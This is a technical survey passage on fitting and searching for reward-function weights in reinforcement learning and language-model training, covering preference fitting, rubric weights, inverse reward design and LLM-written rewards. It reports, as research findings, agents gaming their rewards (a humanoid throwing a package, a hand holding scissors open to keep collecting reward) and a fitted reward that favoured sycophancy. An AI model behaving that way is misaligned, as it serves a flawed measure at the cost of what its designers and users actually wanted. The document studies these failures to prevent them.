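The five practitioners whose lunar-landing agents seldom reached the pad were one group in a 2026 study of 11 people. Muslimani and colleagues asked all 11 to set the weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of runs. Participants watched 15 of these pairs and then adjusted the weights to match the expert's preferences. They could all see each run's return under their current weights, and six could also see the TAC.

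| | TAC shown | TAC not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Average number of adjustments | 44 | 50 |
| Landing success of trained agents | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Standard error of landing success | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Participants who saw the score also reported a 30% lower mental workload. Seeing a single number apparently helped, even though all participants could have worked out the agreement from the returns.

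With so few people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Five success rates can average 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20 only if one is close to 1 and the other four are close to 0. One more good set of weights in that group would have doubled its average. The difference was significant in a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement (p = 0.042), but a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

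### A loss function that tolerates wrong answers

Since even the participants with the score needed dozens of adjustments, the researchers tried to fit the weights automatically. TAC itself gives a fitting algorithm little to follow. In the car example, raising the crash penalty from 50 to 89 leaves the score at 0.67, and it then jumps to 1 just above 90. Soft-TAC replaces the jump with a smooth curve:

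Soft-TAC = average of [y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))]

loss = 1 − Soft-TAC

Here y is 1 if the person prefers run 1 and −1 if they prefer run 2. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a larger α makes the rise steeper. As α goes to infinity, Soft-TAC becomes TAC.

Soft-TAC and cross-entropy differ most on pairs that the current weights misrank by a wide margin. The table shows the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the difference in returns, for a single pair with α = 1.

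| Preferred run's lead under the current weights | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull under Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With cross-entropy, the pairs where the reward disagrees most strongly with the person's choice have the most influence on the weights. That helps if the weights are wrong, but not if the person clicked the wrong button or judged something that the reward can't measure. Soft-TAC gives those pairs little influence and gives the most to pairs that the reward scores almost equally.

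Muslimani and colleagues prove that random mistakes in the labels don't change which reward function minimizes the Soft-TAC loss, if each label is more likely to be right than wrong. The reason is that a pair's loss under the right label, L, and its loss under the wrong label always add up to 2. If the label is wrong with probability η, the expected loss is

(1 − η) × L + η × (2 − L) = 2η + (1 − 2η) × L

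For η below 0.5, this is lowest where L is lowest. But η can differ between pairs, so mistakes reduce the influence of some pairs more than others. This is harmless if some set of weights ranks every pair correctly. Otherwise, it can change which weights are the best compromise. The proof lets α go to infinity and concerns the average over all possible data, so it does not show that 148 comparisons are enough. It also does not cover a rater who is wrong more than half the time about a certain kind of pair, such as one who usually prefers flattery.

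Weights fitted to the 148 Lunar Lander comparisons led to a landing success of 0.70 with Soft-TAC and 0.50 with cross-entropy, a difference that was not significant. The simulation's default reward led to 1.00. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, neural rewards were trained on thousands of comparisons per person. Agents reached average returns of 1,011 with the Soft-TAC rewards and 991 with the cross-entropy rewards, far below the 2,540 they reached with the true reward.

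The advantage was clearest in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. The researchers fitted only one or two weights for each driving style and left the rest at their defaults.

| Intended style | Fitted weight | Default | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Progress | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Aggressive | Overtaking | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Aggressive | Collision penalty | 0.5 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
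| Timid | Overtaking | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Timid | Collision penalty | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

For the fast style, the researchers generated 1,429 preferences from lap times. Some pairs remained misranked, and under cross-entropy their effect on the progress weight cancelled that of the other pairs, so the weight stalled at half its default. Soft-TAC agents averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, compared with 277.7 for cross-entropy and 276.0 for the default. The researchers did not test raising the progress weight by hand, which might have worked as well.

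The other two styles, aggressive and timid, used 118 preferences. Aggressive Soft-TAC agents left the track more often than the other agents and collided more than those with the default reward, but they did not finish significantly higher. Timid agents collided less than those with the default reward and finished further back.

### Rankings from the task specification

If the designer has already written down the stages of a task, a program can rank the runs without asking anyone. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses a finite automaton, a diagram of stages like a reward machine's but without reward amounts. One version of the method scores each run by

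score = a × (sub-tasks completed in order) − b × (distance to the next sub-task)

This formula has weights too, but they hardly matter because the method uses only the order of the scores. In a Door-Key grid where no distance exceeds 10 tiles, any a more than ten times as large as b gives the same ranking. The run with more completed sub-tasks always wins, and distance breaks ties. The method then trains a reward model to give the better run a higher return by at least a margin m, with the loss

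max(0, m − (return of the better run − return of the worse run))

In the static version, the reward model learns once from runs by a random policy, which may rarely get past the early stages. The dynamic version ranks new runs as the agent improves. If the agent discovers a key loop, the automaton can rank runs containing the loop below completed ones, and the next reward model can correct the mistake.

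Alinejad and colleagues tested both versions on six tasks with ordered sub-tasks, including crafting a sword and running a warehouse robot. One baseline was a reward machine that gave 1 for each move forward and subtracted 0.1 per step, and another was a hand-made reward that gave 3 for each sub-task completed in order and 9 for finishing. The dynamic version was the most efficient on two of the four grid tasks, and both versions were competitive on the other two. Both outperformed every baseline on the two larger tasks. Each baseline had only one set of reward amounts, so better-tuned amounts might have narrowed the gap.

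The paper also proves that the learned policy is nearly optimal for the true objective, assuming the learned return is numerically close to the true return on most runs. This is a strong assumption, because a ranking doesn't determine the sizes of returns.

### Weights on rules and rubrics

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they grade answers against a list of criteria. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from OpenAI in which a language model checks each answer for simple properties, such as whether it refuses, apologizes or sounds judgmental. The method then adds a weighted sum of the results to the score from an existing reward model for helpfulness.

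As in RLAF, the specification supplies the rankings. The researchers' rules state which combinations of properties are ideal, less good or unacceptable, and a model writes four answers to each prompt with known properties. For each pair of answers, the weights then minimize

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

Suppose the helpfulness model gives 3 points to an answer with dangerous instructions and 1 to a polite refusal. The loss reaches zero only when the rules give the refusal at least 3 points more than the dangerous answer. Fitting the rule weights therefore sets their size relative to the existing reward, as well as their proportions to one another. About 300 prompts per category were enough, because each category had only around 20 weights.

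| Training signal | Answers without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

People judged the answers in this test, and the F1 score combines the two percentages. The lead over training on helpfulness alone looks small here, but the rules raised the share of safe answers from 69% to 96% on a separate set of unsafe requests.

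Fitting works less well when the answers vary little on the criteria being weighted. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's public document on how its model Claude should behave into 329 criteria. Many described behaviour that seldom or never occurred in the candidate answers, so rankings of those answers gave little information about the weights of those criteria. The researchers fitted weights for 89 criteria to rankings that language models made using the document as a guide.

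The reward fitted for Google's Gemma 3 model had an obvious error: its weight on sycophancy was positive, although the document discourages sycophancy. The researchers could see this weight and change it, whereas the error might have gone unnoticed in a single overall score. A stronger penalty on sycophancy made the trained models' ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The researchers also tried setting the sign of nearly every weight in advance, much as Zhou and Li did with their holes, and got similar results.

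Changing one weight usually had the intended effect, but conflicts between goals remained. For example, raising the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more harmful. The experiments used each reward to choose among existing answers and then trained the model to imitate the chosen ones. Reinforcement learning optimizes more strongly for high scores, so it could exploit faults in the reward that this procedure did not reveal.

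Another approach, used in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), is to compare the criteria themselves. A language model judges which criterion in each pair is more important, and the method revises inconsistent judgments before computing weights. These weights predicted preferences up to 5.79% more accurately than equal weights. Training a small model with them improved its win rate on a standard test by 41% over the untrained model, compared with 14% for equal weights. Comparing every pair takes 45 judgments for 10 criteria and 190 for 20.

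*RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, found no such benefit from weights that a language model writes for each task. The generated weights changed usefulness by at most one point and lowered safety by 0.1 to 3 points compared with one fixed set of weights for all tasks. The two findings are compatible, because *RUBAS* used a sensible fixed set as its baseline, not equal weights. It may be that some criteria deserve more weight than others but the best weights vary little from task to task.

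Other methods try to infer only the order of the weights, or to estimate properties of the criteria that weights don't capture. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for supportive conversations. A rubric can, for the wrong reasons, favour the answer people preferred, so the training also rewards putting the weights in the right order, without specifying their values. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weight sets how much a criterion should count, not how well it separates the current answers. It uses a model from educational testing to estimate each criterion's difficulty and how sharply it distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

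### Treating hand-set weights as evidence

A designer who sets weights by hand usually has particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat the weights as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations and remain uncertain about what they wanted in others.

Let w̃ be the designer's draft and w a candidate for the true weights. The method works out how an agent would behave with the draft in the environment the designer considered, and records the average totals of each measured quantity as φ̃. It assumes that designers tend to write drafts that lead to good behaviour there:

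P(w̃ given w) = e^(β × w·φ̃) ÷ Z(w)

The product w·φ̃ is the true value of the behaviour, and β measures how competent the designer is. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every draft the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate:

P(w given w̃) ∝ P(w̃ given w) × P(w)

where P(w) is its probability before anyone sees the draft. One way to approximate this is to pretend that the agent has watched β demonstrations of the draft's behaviour, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

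In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, and the environment they have in mind contains none, so the total for lava in φ̃ is zero for every possible draft. The draft therefore provides no evidence about the lava weight. If weights of +10, 0 and −10 were equally likely before seeing the draft, they are still equally likely afterwards.

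Suppose the robot can take a short route of 6 steps that crosses 2 lava tiles, or a safe route of 10 steps. Each step gives a reward of −1.

| Route | Lava weight +10 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, through lava | 14 | −6 | −26 | −6 | −26 |
| Long, around it | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

If a robot takes the designer's draft literally, it treats the missing lava weight as zero and drives through the lava. A robot that maximizes the average reward across the possible weights does the same, because averaging discards the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst-case reward, so it goes around the lava.

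Another test used two sensors that always agree in the original environment. The draft puts weight on only one sensor, but putting it on the other would have produced the same behaviour. When lava later reads as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other, the cautious robot heads for a target that reads as the target on both.

The method reliably avoided lava in small grid worlds with labelled terrain. It also worked when the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings per tile and no label for lava. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each tile into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

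The same reasoning applies to misweighting. Suppose an agent in Hungry-Thirsty knew that the designer had considered only the near layout when choosing 0.5 as the reward for being hungry but not thirsty. It would also treat lower values as plausible, including ones that make eating the better choice in the far layout.

A cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The method also requires solving many planning problems. It assumes that the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the available measurements and that designers' errors are random, but experts who grade each state separately make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

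### One environment at a time

A designer who wants one set of weights to work in several environments often fixes the behaviour in one and spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan's *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets people write a separate draft for each environment. It then multiplies the evidence from all of them:

P(w given all drafts) ∝ P(w) × P(draft 1 given w) × P(draft 2 given w) × …

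Averaging the drafts directly would not work, because their scales may differ. Suppose a designer penalises a robot arm in one room by 10 for approaching a vase and 4 for approaching a table, and in another room by 8 for a person and 2 for a vase. The vase weights of 10 and 2 don't conflict. If the resulting behaviour shows that the vase must count at least twice as much as the table, and the person at least three times as much as the vase, then the person must count at least six times as much as the table, even though neither room contained both.

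The researchers tested the method with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm with four weights. Drafting weights separately for each environment took 51% less time on average than drafting a single set for all of them. It also reduced regret, the shortfall from the best possible true reward, by 70% in new environments. The participants were online workers who saw the desired path in advance, so the study did not test how well designers do when they also have to decide what they want.

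In further tests, separate drafts helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two, separate and joint drafts were both easy to write, and with all five, each separate draft was as hard to write as a joint one. Separate drafts clearly saved time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, though they still led to lower regret.

Environments where few sets of weights produce the right behaviour took longer to solve but led to lower regret, because a correct draft there rules out more alternatives. This suggests choosing the environments deliberately. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, let the program propose the next one. It keeps a collection of plausible weights and looks for the environment whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most:

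information gain = current uncertainty − expected uncertainty after the designer's answer

If four equally plausible sets of weights all produce the same driving on an empty road, testing that road doesn't help the program choose between them. In a scene where two of the sets would make the car brake and the other two would make it overtake, the designer's choice between braking and overtaking can rule out half of them.

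He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into another lane, using a reward with six weights. With simulated designers, the proposed scenes led to better weights than random scenes or the most crowded ones. Some revealing scenes were nearly empty, including one with just two other vehicles in which the current weights caused a crash. In a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, the method also led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and leaving the road.

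The search takes a lot of computation because the program has to plan a route for every plausible set of weights in every candidate scene. With 100 of each, that is 10,000 planning problems per proposal. The program can propose only scenes its simulator can generate, so it wouldn't help a designer who forgot to include lava in the simulator.

### What each kind of data can determine

| Data | What it can determine | What it leaves open |
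|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Which behaviour should score best in the environments shown | Rewards for outcomes that experts avoid |
| Comparisons of runs | Exchange rates between outcomes, including bad ones | Weights on outcomes that always occur together |
| Rankings from a specification | The order of the stages | Trade-offs that the specification doesn't mention |
| Grades on each criterion | Which criteria an answer meets | How much each criterion should count |
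| Hand-set weights and their environments | Which trade-offs the designer got right there | Anything that did not occur there |

Weights are often hard to infer from comparisons because some outcomes occur together. If the trip with fewer hard stops is also the faster one in every pair, the passenger's answers can't separate comfort from speed, however many pairs they judge. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related point about rubrics. If the weights are known, grades on each criterion determine which of two answers is better, but a preference between the answers does not reveal which criteria they met.

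No source in the table determines which intermediate rewards make an agent learn fastest. In Door-Key, if a person prefers a run that ends with the key to one that ends without it nine times out of ten, the implied pickup reward is ln 9 ≈ 2.2. That number measures the person's opinion of partial progress. Two reward functions with the same TAC can still differ greatly in learning speed, so a designer has to train agents on both to find out which is faster.

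## Searching for weights that raise a task score

If a designer can score a finished agent on the task measure, a program can search for good weights by experiment. The program proposes a set of weights, trains an agent with them, scores the agent, and uses the score to choose the next set. Unlike fitting weights to demonstrations or comparisons, this search can reveal which intermediate rewards make an agent learn fastest.

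### The outer loop and its cost

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, describe the search as two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, which turns weights w into a policy A(w). The outer loop looks for the weights that maximize

O(A(w))

where O is the policy's average score on the task measure. The agent doesn't learn from O, so O can be sparse. In Door-Key it could simply be the share of runs that reach the goal, or the number of training steps before that share passes 90%, with fewer counting as better.

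The earliest version of this search was exhaustive. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes how Singh and colleagues in 2009 trained a Q-learning agent under every reward function in a grid of values for states such as hunger and thirst, then kept the best one. This works for tiny problems, but with ten possible values for each of the five holes in the Door-Key sketch, it would take 100,000 training runs.

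Dierkes and colleagues used a program called DEHB, which saves time by combining good earlier candidates into new ones and by giving most candidates only a short trial. A candidate may train for a ninth of the full number of steps, then a third, and then the full number if it keeps doing well. This can eliminate weights that start slowly but end well. Even so, each search used as much computation as 133 full training runs with PPO or 80 with soft actor-critic (SAC). The searches took from about 4 hours for a lunar lander to 120 hours for a robot arm wiping a table.

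Luck also inflates the score of the best set of weights. Suppose 80 sets are equally good, with a true score of 50, and randomness in training adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 80 scores will be about 74. Averaging three training runs per set lowers this to about 64, which is still 14 points too high. Dierkes and colleagues averaged three runs during the search, then trained ten new agents with each winning set and reported only the new scores.

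### Tuning weights and algorithm settings together

The best weights depend on settings such as the learning rate and the discount factor, as Booth and colleagues found in Hungry-Thirsty. Dierkes and colleagues mapped this dependence on the lunar lander by training ten agents on every combination of 100 values of one reward weight and 100 values of one PPO setting, or 100,000 agents per map. The best weight for distance to the landing pad changed greatly with the settings, while the best weight for tilting hardly changed and was mostly near zero. Some weights failed at every setting.

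This creates a circular problem for a designer who tunes the weights and the algorithm's settings in turn, because each choice is good only for the current value of the other. The researchers therefore compared three searches with the same budget: one over the weights, one over the settings, and one over both. The table gives median task scores.

| Task and algorithm | Neither tuned | Weights only | Settings only | Both |
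|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar landing time, PPO (lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| Lunar landing time, SAC (lower is better) | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Distance walked by a four-legged robot, PPO | 6785 | 6706 | 8111 | 8049 |
| Distance walked by a humanoid, PPO | 4196 | 4464 | 4826 | 5433 |
| Distance walked by a humanoid, SAC | 3273 | 5284 | 4881 | 6033 |
| Dirt wiped from a table, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

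The joint search had more numbers to choose, but it usually did about as well as the better of the other two searches, or better. It helped most with the humanoid. On the wiping task, nearly all the gain came from the algorithm's settings. A designer who had tuned only the weights for that task might have concluded that the reward function needed new terms.

The reward weights did not always need a careful search. In another test, DEHB chose the settings while the weights were picked at random. With SAC, this scored 5913 on the humanoid task and 134 on the wiping task, close to the scores from the full joint search.

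The outer loop can also search for weights that give consistent scores. When the researchers had it maximise the average task score minus the standard deviation, the SAC humanoid's scores varied by about 1% between runs instead of 12%, without reducing the distance it travelled.

### Reward code written by language models

DEHB can adjust only the terms that someone has already written. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 write the terms as well. GPT-4 is given a description of the task and the simulator's source code with any existing reward removed. It writes 16 reward functions in Python, and Eureka trains an agent on each. Eureka then shows GPT-4 the reward function whose agent got the best task score, along with a record of how each term's value changed during training, and asks for 16 improved versions. The record helps because a low score alone doesn't show whether,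 for example, the agent ignored a term or earned as much from it as it could.

After five rounds, the system returns the reward function with the highest task score. The researchers ran the search five times per task, which took up to 400 training runs. On 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, Eureka's reward functions beat those written by the experts who had designed the tasks, even though the learning algorithm's settings had been chosen to suit the experts' rewards. But Eureka could choose the best of hundreds of scored attempts, so the result reflects the whole search, not just GPT-4's judgment.

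GPT-4 could change an amount, rewrite a term's formula or add a new term. One published example, for a robot hand that rotates an object, ends with

0.5 × rotation reward + 0.3 × distance reward − 0.2 × speed penalty

The speed penalty looks like a mistake. It starts when the object's rotation speed passes 0.5, but it is proportional to e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), which shrinks as the speed rises. The penalty is 0.2 at a speed just over 0.5 and only 0.016 at 1.0. The search favors correcting such a term only if the term lowers the task score.

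Language models may be better at choosing reward terms than at setting their numerical values. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined Eureka's searches on one set of robot tasks and found that performance fell during the search in 23% of cases. In three quarters of these, the model changed only numerical values. On one task, the model kept switching between the same few values.

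Their own method lets a language model write the terms and leaves the amounts to Bayesian optimization. This technique fits a statistical model to the scores so far, which predicts the score of any untried weights and how uncertain that prediction is. It then tries the weights with the largest expected improvement:

average of max(0, predicted score − best score so far)

Suppose the best score so far is 70. One candidate has a predicted score of 70 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has 65 with a standard deviation of 10. Their expected improvements are about 0.4 and 2.0, so the program tries the second, which will probably score below 70 but could score well above it.

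With equal numbers of simulations, this method succeeded 67.5% of the time on two-handed manipulation tasks, compared with 46.6% for Eureka. It also needed about half as many simulations to reach its best results. Performance dropped when the language model chose the amounts in the inner search instead. That model was from December 2024, however, and newer ones may handle numbers better.

Other systems combine the two approaches or train the reward designer. *MLREF* (2026) asks a language model for weights and uses them as one input to a numerical search. Its prompt tells the model to avoid negative weights and keep any one term from dominating, roughly as a human designer would. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains the model that proposes rewards, using the resulting agents' scores as its own reward. In mathematics, this worked better than rewarding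 only the final outcome, whereas adding the same extra terms directly made results worse.

### What helps the search

Eureka now has so many variants that it is hard to tell which of their features matter. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that implements 14 methods in one framework. The researchers compared six of them on simulated robot tasks, using the same language model to write all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 agents per search, and the sixth trained only four. A search on the humanoid tasks averaged about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

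REvolve, which keeps several groups of reward functions and combines the better ones, did best overall. None of the other five methods consistently beat the rest. One of them, R*, adjusts the amounts separately from the terms, so doing this doesn't guarantee an advantage. However, R* fits the amounts to comparisons made by programs that a language model writes, not directly to the task score.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

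- saving the version of each agent that earned the most under its own reward during training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- using task success to judge the candidates
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

With 30 comparisons at the usual 95% confidence level, chance alone would produce about one apparent improvement, so perhaps not all four are real. But simple choices also worked well together. The researchers tried 24 configurations on four tasks, then added five choices to an existing method. The resulting method and a close variant ranked first and second overall, even without the tasks used for development.

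Later rounds of search brought smaller gains. The researchers suggest this is because most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients instead of changing the structure. As further evidence, they measured how far each round's best reward function was from the simulator's own, ignoring differences due to potential-based shaping. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average distance rose slightly over five rounds for every method tested. The slight rise is consistent with small adjustments, but it doesn't measure how much the reward functions changed between rounds. The gains may also have shrunk because existing methods were already near the maximum score on six of those ten tasks, which left little room for improvement.

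### Retuning two poor rewards in Gran Turismo

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the terms and weights of a reward function for racing in Gran Turismo 7. They had no task score to guide the search, so another model compared the trained agents using videos and driving data, and a person commented on the winner of each round. GT Sophy, the game's existing champion-level agent, takes about ten days to train, so the researchers gave agents a fifth of that training during the search. Three of the ten searches produced an agent that finished higher on average than GT Sophy, whose reward function experts had refined.

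The researchers took the reward function from the best search as a reference and picked two poor ones from other searches. They kept the terms of the poor ones and adjusted the weights until the rewards on recorded laps correlated almost perfectly with the reference's, then trained new agents. One of the adjusted functions produced a much better driver. The other produced an agent that finished in a better position than before but caused more collisions and still did worse than one trained on the reference.

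In the first case, the language model chose adequate terms but gave them the wrong weights. In the second, the terms may have been inadequate, but the researchers tuned the weights to match another reward function rather than to improve the agent's driving, so different weights might have worked.

Pan and colleagues found that two rewards can be correlated even when training on one lowers the other. A wrong weight on a rare event is especially hard to detect from a correlation. Suppose a progress reward has a standard deviation of 1 and a collision happens on one step in a thousand. If the collision penalty should be 5 but is set to 1, the correct and incorrect reward functions still have a correlation of 0.99, because collisions are too rare to affect it much.

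The test covered only two reward functions, so it can't show how often tuning the weights is enough. But after similar tuning, nearly all the reward functions from the searches correlated almost perfectly with the best one. The language model had mostly produced the same few components with different weights, and Ma and colleagues think better weight tuning could produce good agents more consistently.

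### Predicting the result without training

If a program could predict what a set of weights would do, it could skip most of the training runs. For language models, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, do this by combining models that have each been trained on one of the rewards. The method relies on a common feature of language-model training, a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, if P₀ is the original model's probability for an answer and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities after training on each reward alone, then training on the weighted sum α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ gives a probability proportional to

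P₀ × (P₁ ÷ P₀)^α₁ × (P₂ ÷ P₀)^α₂

Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a long correct answer or a short wrong one. Training for correctness alone makes the correct answer four times as likely as the wrong one, and training for brevity alone makes the short answer nine times as likely as the long one. If correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity 0.5, the odds of the correct answer are 4 to 9^0.5, or 4 to 3, which is a probability of 57%. If both weights are 1, the odds are 4 to 9, or 31%. Without training a model on either combination, the designer can calculate that the short wrong answer becomes more likely than the correct one when the brevity weight exceeds about 0.63.

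Five training runs are enough to preview any weighted sum of five rewards. The preview is approximate because the method combines probabilities for each word or word fragment instead of for whole answers.

On mathematics problems, the predictions were within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy of models trained on the combined reward, and within 15 tokens of their average response length. Across 32 combinations of simpler rewards, the median error was 19% of the gain from training, compared with a 12% difference between two training runs with different random starts. The researchers had to strengthen the combined effect for these predictions, because the training algorithm, GRPO, normalizes away the size of the rewards.

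Hamidieh and colleagues mostly used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and they didn't test whether the method predicts unintended effects. This matters because a new combination of weights could make it worthwhile to exploit a loophole that none of the separately trained models had found. They also didn't test the method on agents that act in an environment, like the one in Door-Key.

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) train robot agents on many sets of weights across several tasks, and use the results to estimate which reward terms contribute to success. A language model then uses these estimates to write a reward function for a new task in a single attempt. The method is meant to prevent failures like one in which a language model rewarded a robot hand for opening a pair of scissors, and the agent kept them slightly open to go on collecting the reward.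 The method matched search-based ones on new hand-manipulation tasks, but it needs many training runs before the first new task.

### The limits of the task measure

A search for reward weights is limited by the task score it uses to compare agents. If two agents get the same score, the search has no basis for selecting the one that behaves as the designer intended. If the worse-behaved agent scores higher, the search will select the reward weights used to train it.

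*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated humanoid is supposed to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. The task score measures only whether the package arrives, and Eureka found a reward function that taught the humanoid to throw it.

Their own system has a model watch videos of the agents and score each part of the instructions. At one point the humanoid was pushing the package with its torso, so the system multiplied the reward for moving the package by a measure of contact from both hands. If either hand loses contact, that reward falls to zero. In a weighted sum, a large enough reward for moving the package could have made up for the missing contact. On four humanoid tasks, the system followed the instructions better than Eureka (0.70 against 0.47), though it completed the tasks slightly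 less often. A language model gave the instruction-following scores, so they share some of the weaknesses of the method they evaluate.

The BIRD researchers had two human raters watch clips of trained agents and rate how well each completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, which is the reward supplied with the simulator. The raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much. The reference reward was therefore at fault, so a better search would not have fixed the problem.

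In another task, a robot arm should scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, so the size or form of those terms may have been wrong. A designer who uses such a measure to search for training reward weights still has to set the weights within the measure correctly.

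The two raters did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose and had helped write it. They agreed less about naturalness than about completion, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.83. But on the humanoid tasks, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. Problems were less common elsewhere. Across all the tasks with naturalness ratings, 11 of the 75 clips that showed a completed task looked clearly unnatural.

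Replacing the task measure with a model that watches videos helps only when the problem is visible. A video of the scratching arm doesn't show how hard it is pressing. The model that judged videos in BIRD was also least accurate on the best policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings differed from the benchmark's scores by an average of about 0.42 for high-scoring policies, nearly twice as much as for the others. The human raters' error stayed near 0.23 for both groups.

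## Changing weights during training and replacing them with limits

Most of the methods so far look for one set of weights and keep it throughout training. Sometimes no single set works from start to finish. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 for covering a course and pays w for each unit of energy. A beginner that tries to walk covers a tenth of the course and uses 1 unit, so trying earns 0.1 − w, while standing still earns 0. A skilled robot can cover the whole course for 0.8 units, or 95% of it at an easier gait for 0.5 units. The easier gait scores higher when

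0.95 − 0.5w > 1 − 0.8w

which means w has to be above 0.167. But the beginner does better standing still as soon as w passes 0.1. Any energy penalty large enough to improve the skilled robot's gait therefore stops the beginner from ever becoming skilled.

Knox and colleagues suggested raising a collision penalty as the agent improves. Several methods now automate such changes, and others let the designer state a limit while the algorithm sets the penalty.

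### The task first, behaviour later

Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, divide the reward into a task part and a behaviour part, such as penalties for effort and jerky movement:

r = (1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward

In the first stage w is 0. In the second, it rises steadily over 200,000 steps to a target that the designer has chosen.

The researchers compared several rules for when to switch. One switches when the task reward reaches a threshold, and another when the policy scores well on the agent's own value estimates. Neither triggered in a swimming task. The researchers chose a third rule, which switches when a trend line fitted to the recent task reward flattens, provided the agent already earns 1.5 times as much as a random policy. The exact timing mattered little. A fixed switch after 250,000 steps was too early but still beat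 training on the full reward from the start.

The two algorithms they used learn from stored experience, whose rewards would be out of date after the switch. The method therefore stores the two parts of the reward separately and recomputes the total whenever it reuses a step. A step with a task reward of 0.8 and a behaviour reward of −0.4 counts as 0.8 in the first stage, 0.5 at w = 0.25 and 0.2 at w = 0.5. They call this reuse critical for stability, but the evidence is weak. In a test on two tasks, deleting the stored experience at the switch made training less steady but left the final performance about the same. In an earlier version of the work, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) credited the gains mainly to the network trained in the first stage.

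On four robot-arm tasks with a target weight of 0.25, staging raised the success rate from 62.1% to 97.6%. For a mobile robot that had to avoid obstacles, it rose from 52.4% to 65.8%. But at a target weight of 0.75, the arm almost never succeeded with or without staging. This is probably because staging helps the agent discover the task but doesn't change which behaviour scores best under the final reward. If that behaviour is keeping still, the agent can unlearn the task in the second stage.

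This happened easily with the mobile robot. Its reward of 10 for reaching the goal was originally outside the formula. When the researchers moved it into the task part, a target weight of 0.5 cut it to 5, and one version of the agent earned more from behaviour rewards than from reaching the goal. Staging has also done poorly with autonomous trucks, where Pathare and colleagues (2025), cited by Freitag and colleagues, found a three-stage version largely ineffective.

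### A teacher that sets the weights

Staged rewards follow a schedule with one switch. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Training Wheels*, train a second agent, the teacher, to choose the weights throughout. In each round:

1. The teacher looks at the recent weights, the student's recent success at the main task and its recent score on each auxiliary reward.
2. It outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for each auxiliary reward.
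3. The student trains on the main reward plus the weighted auxiliary rewards.
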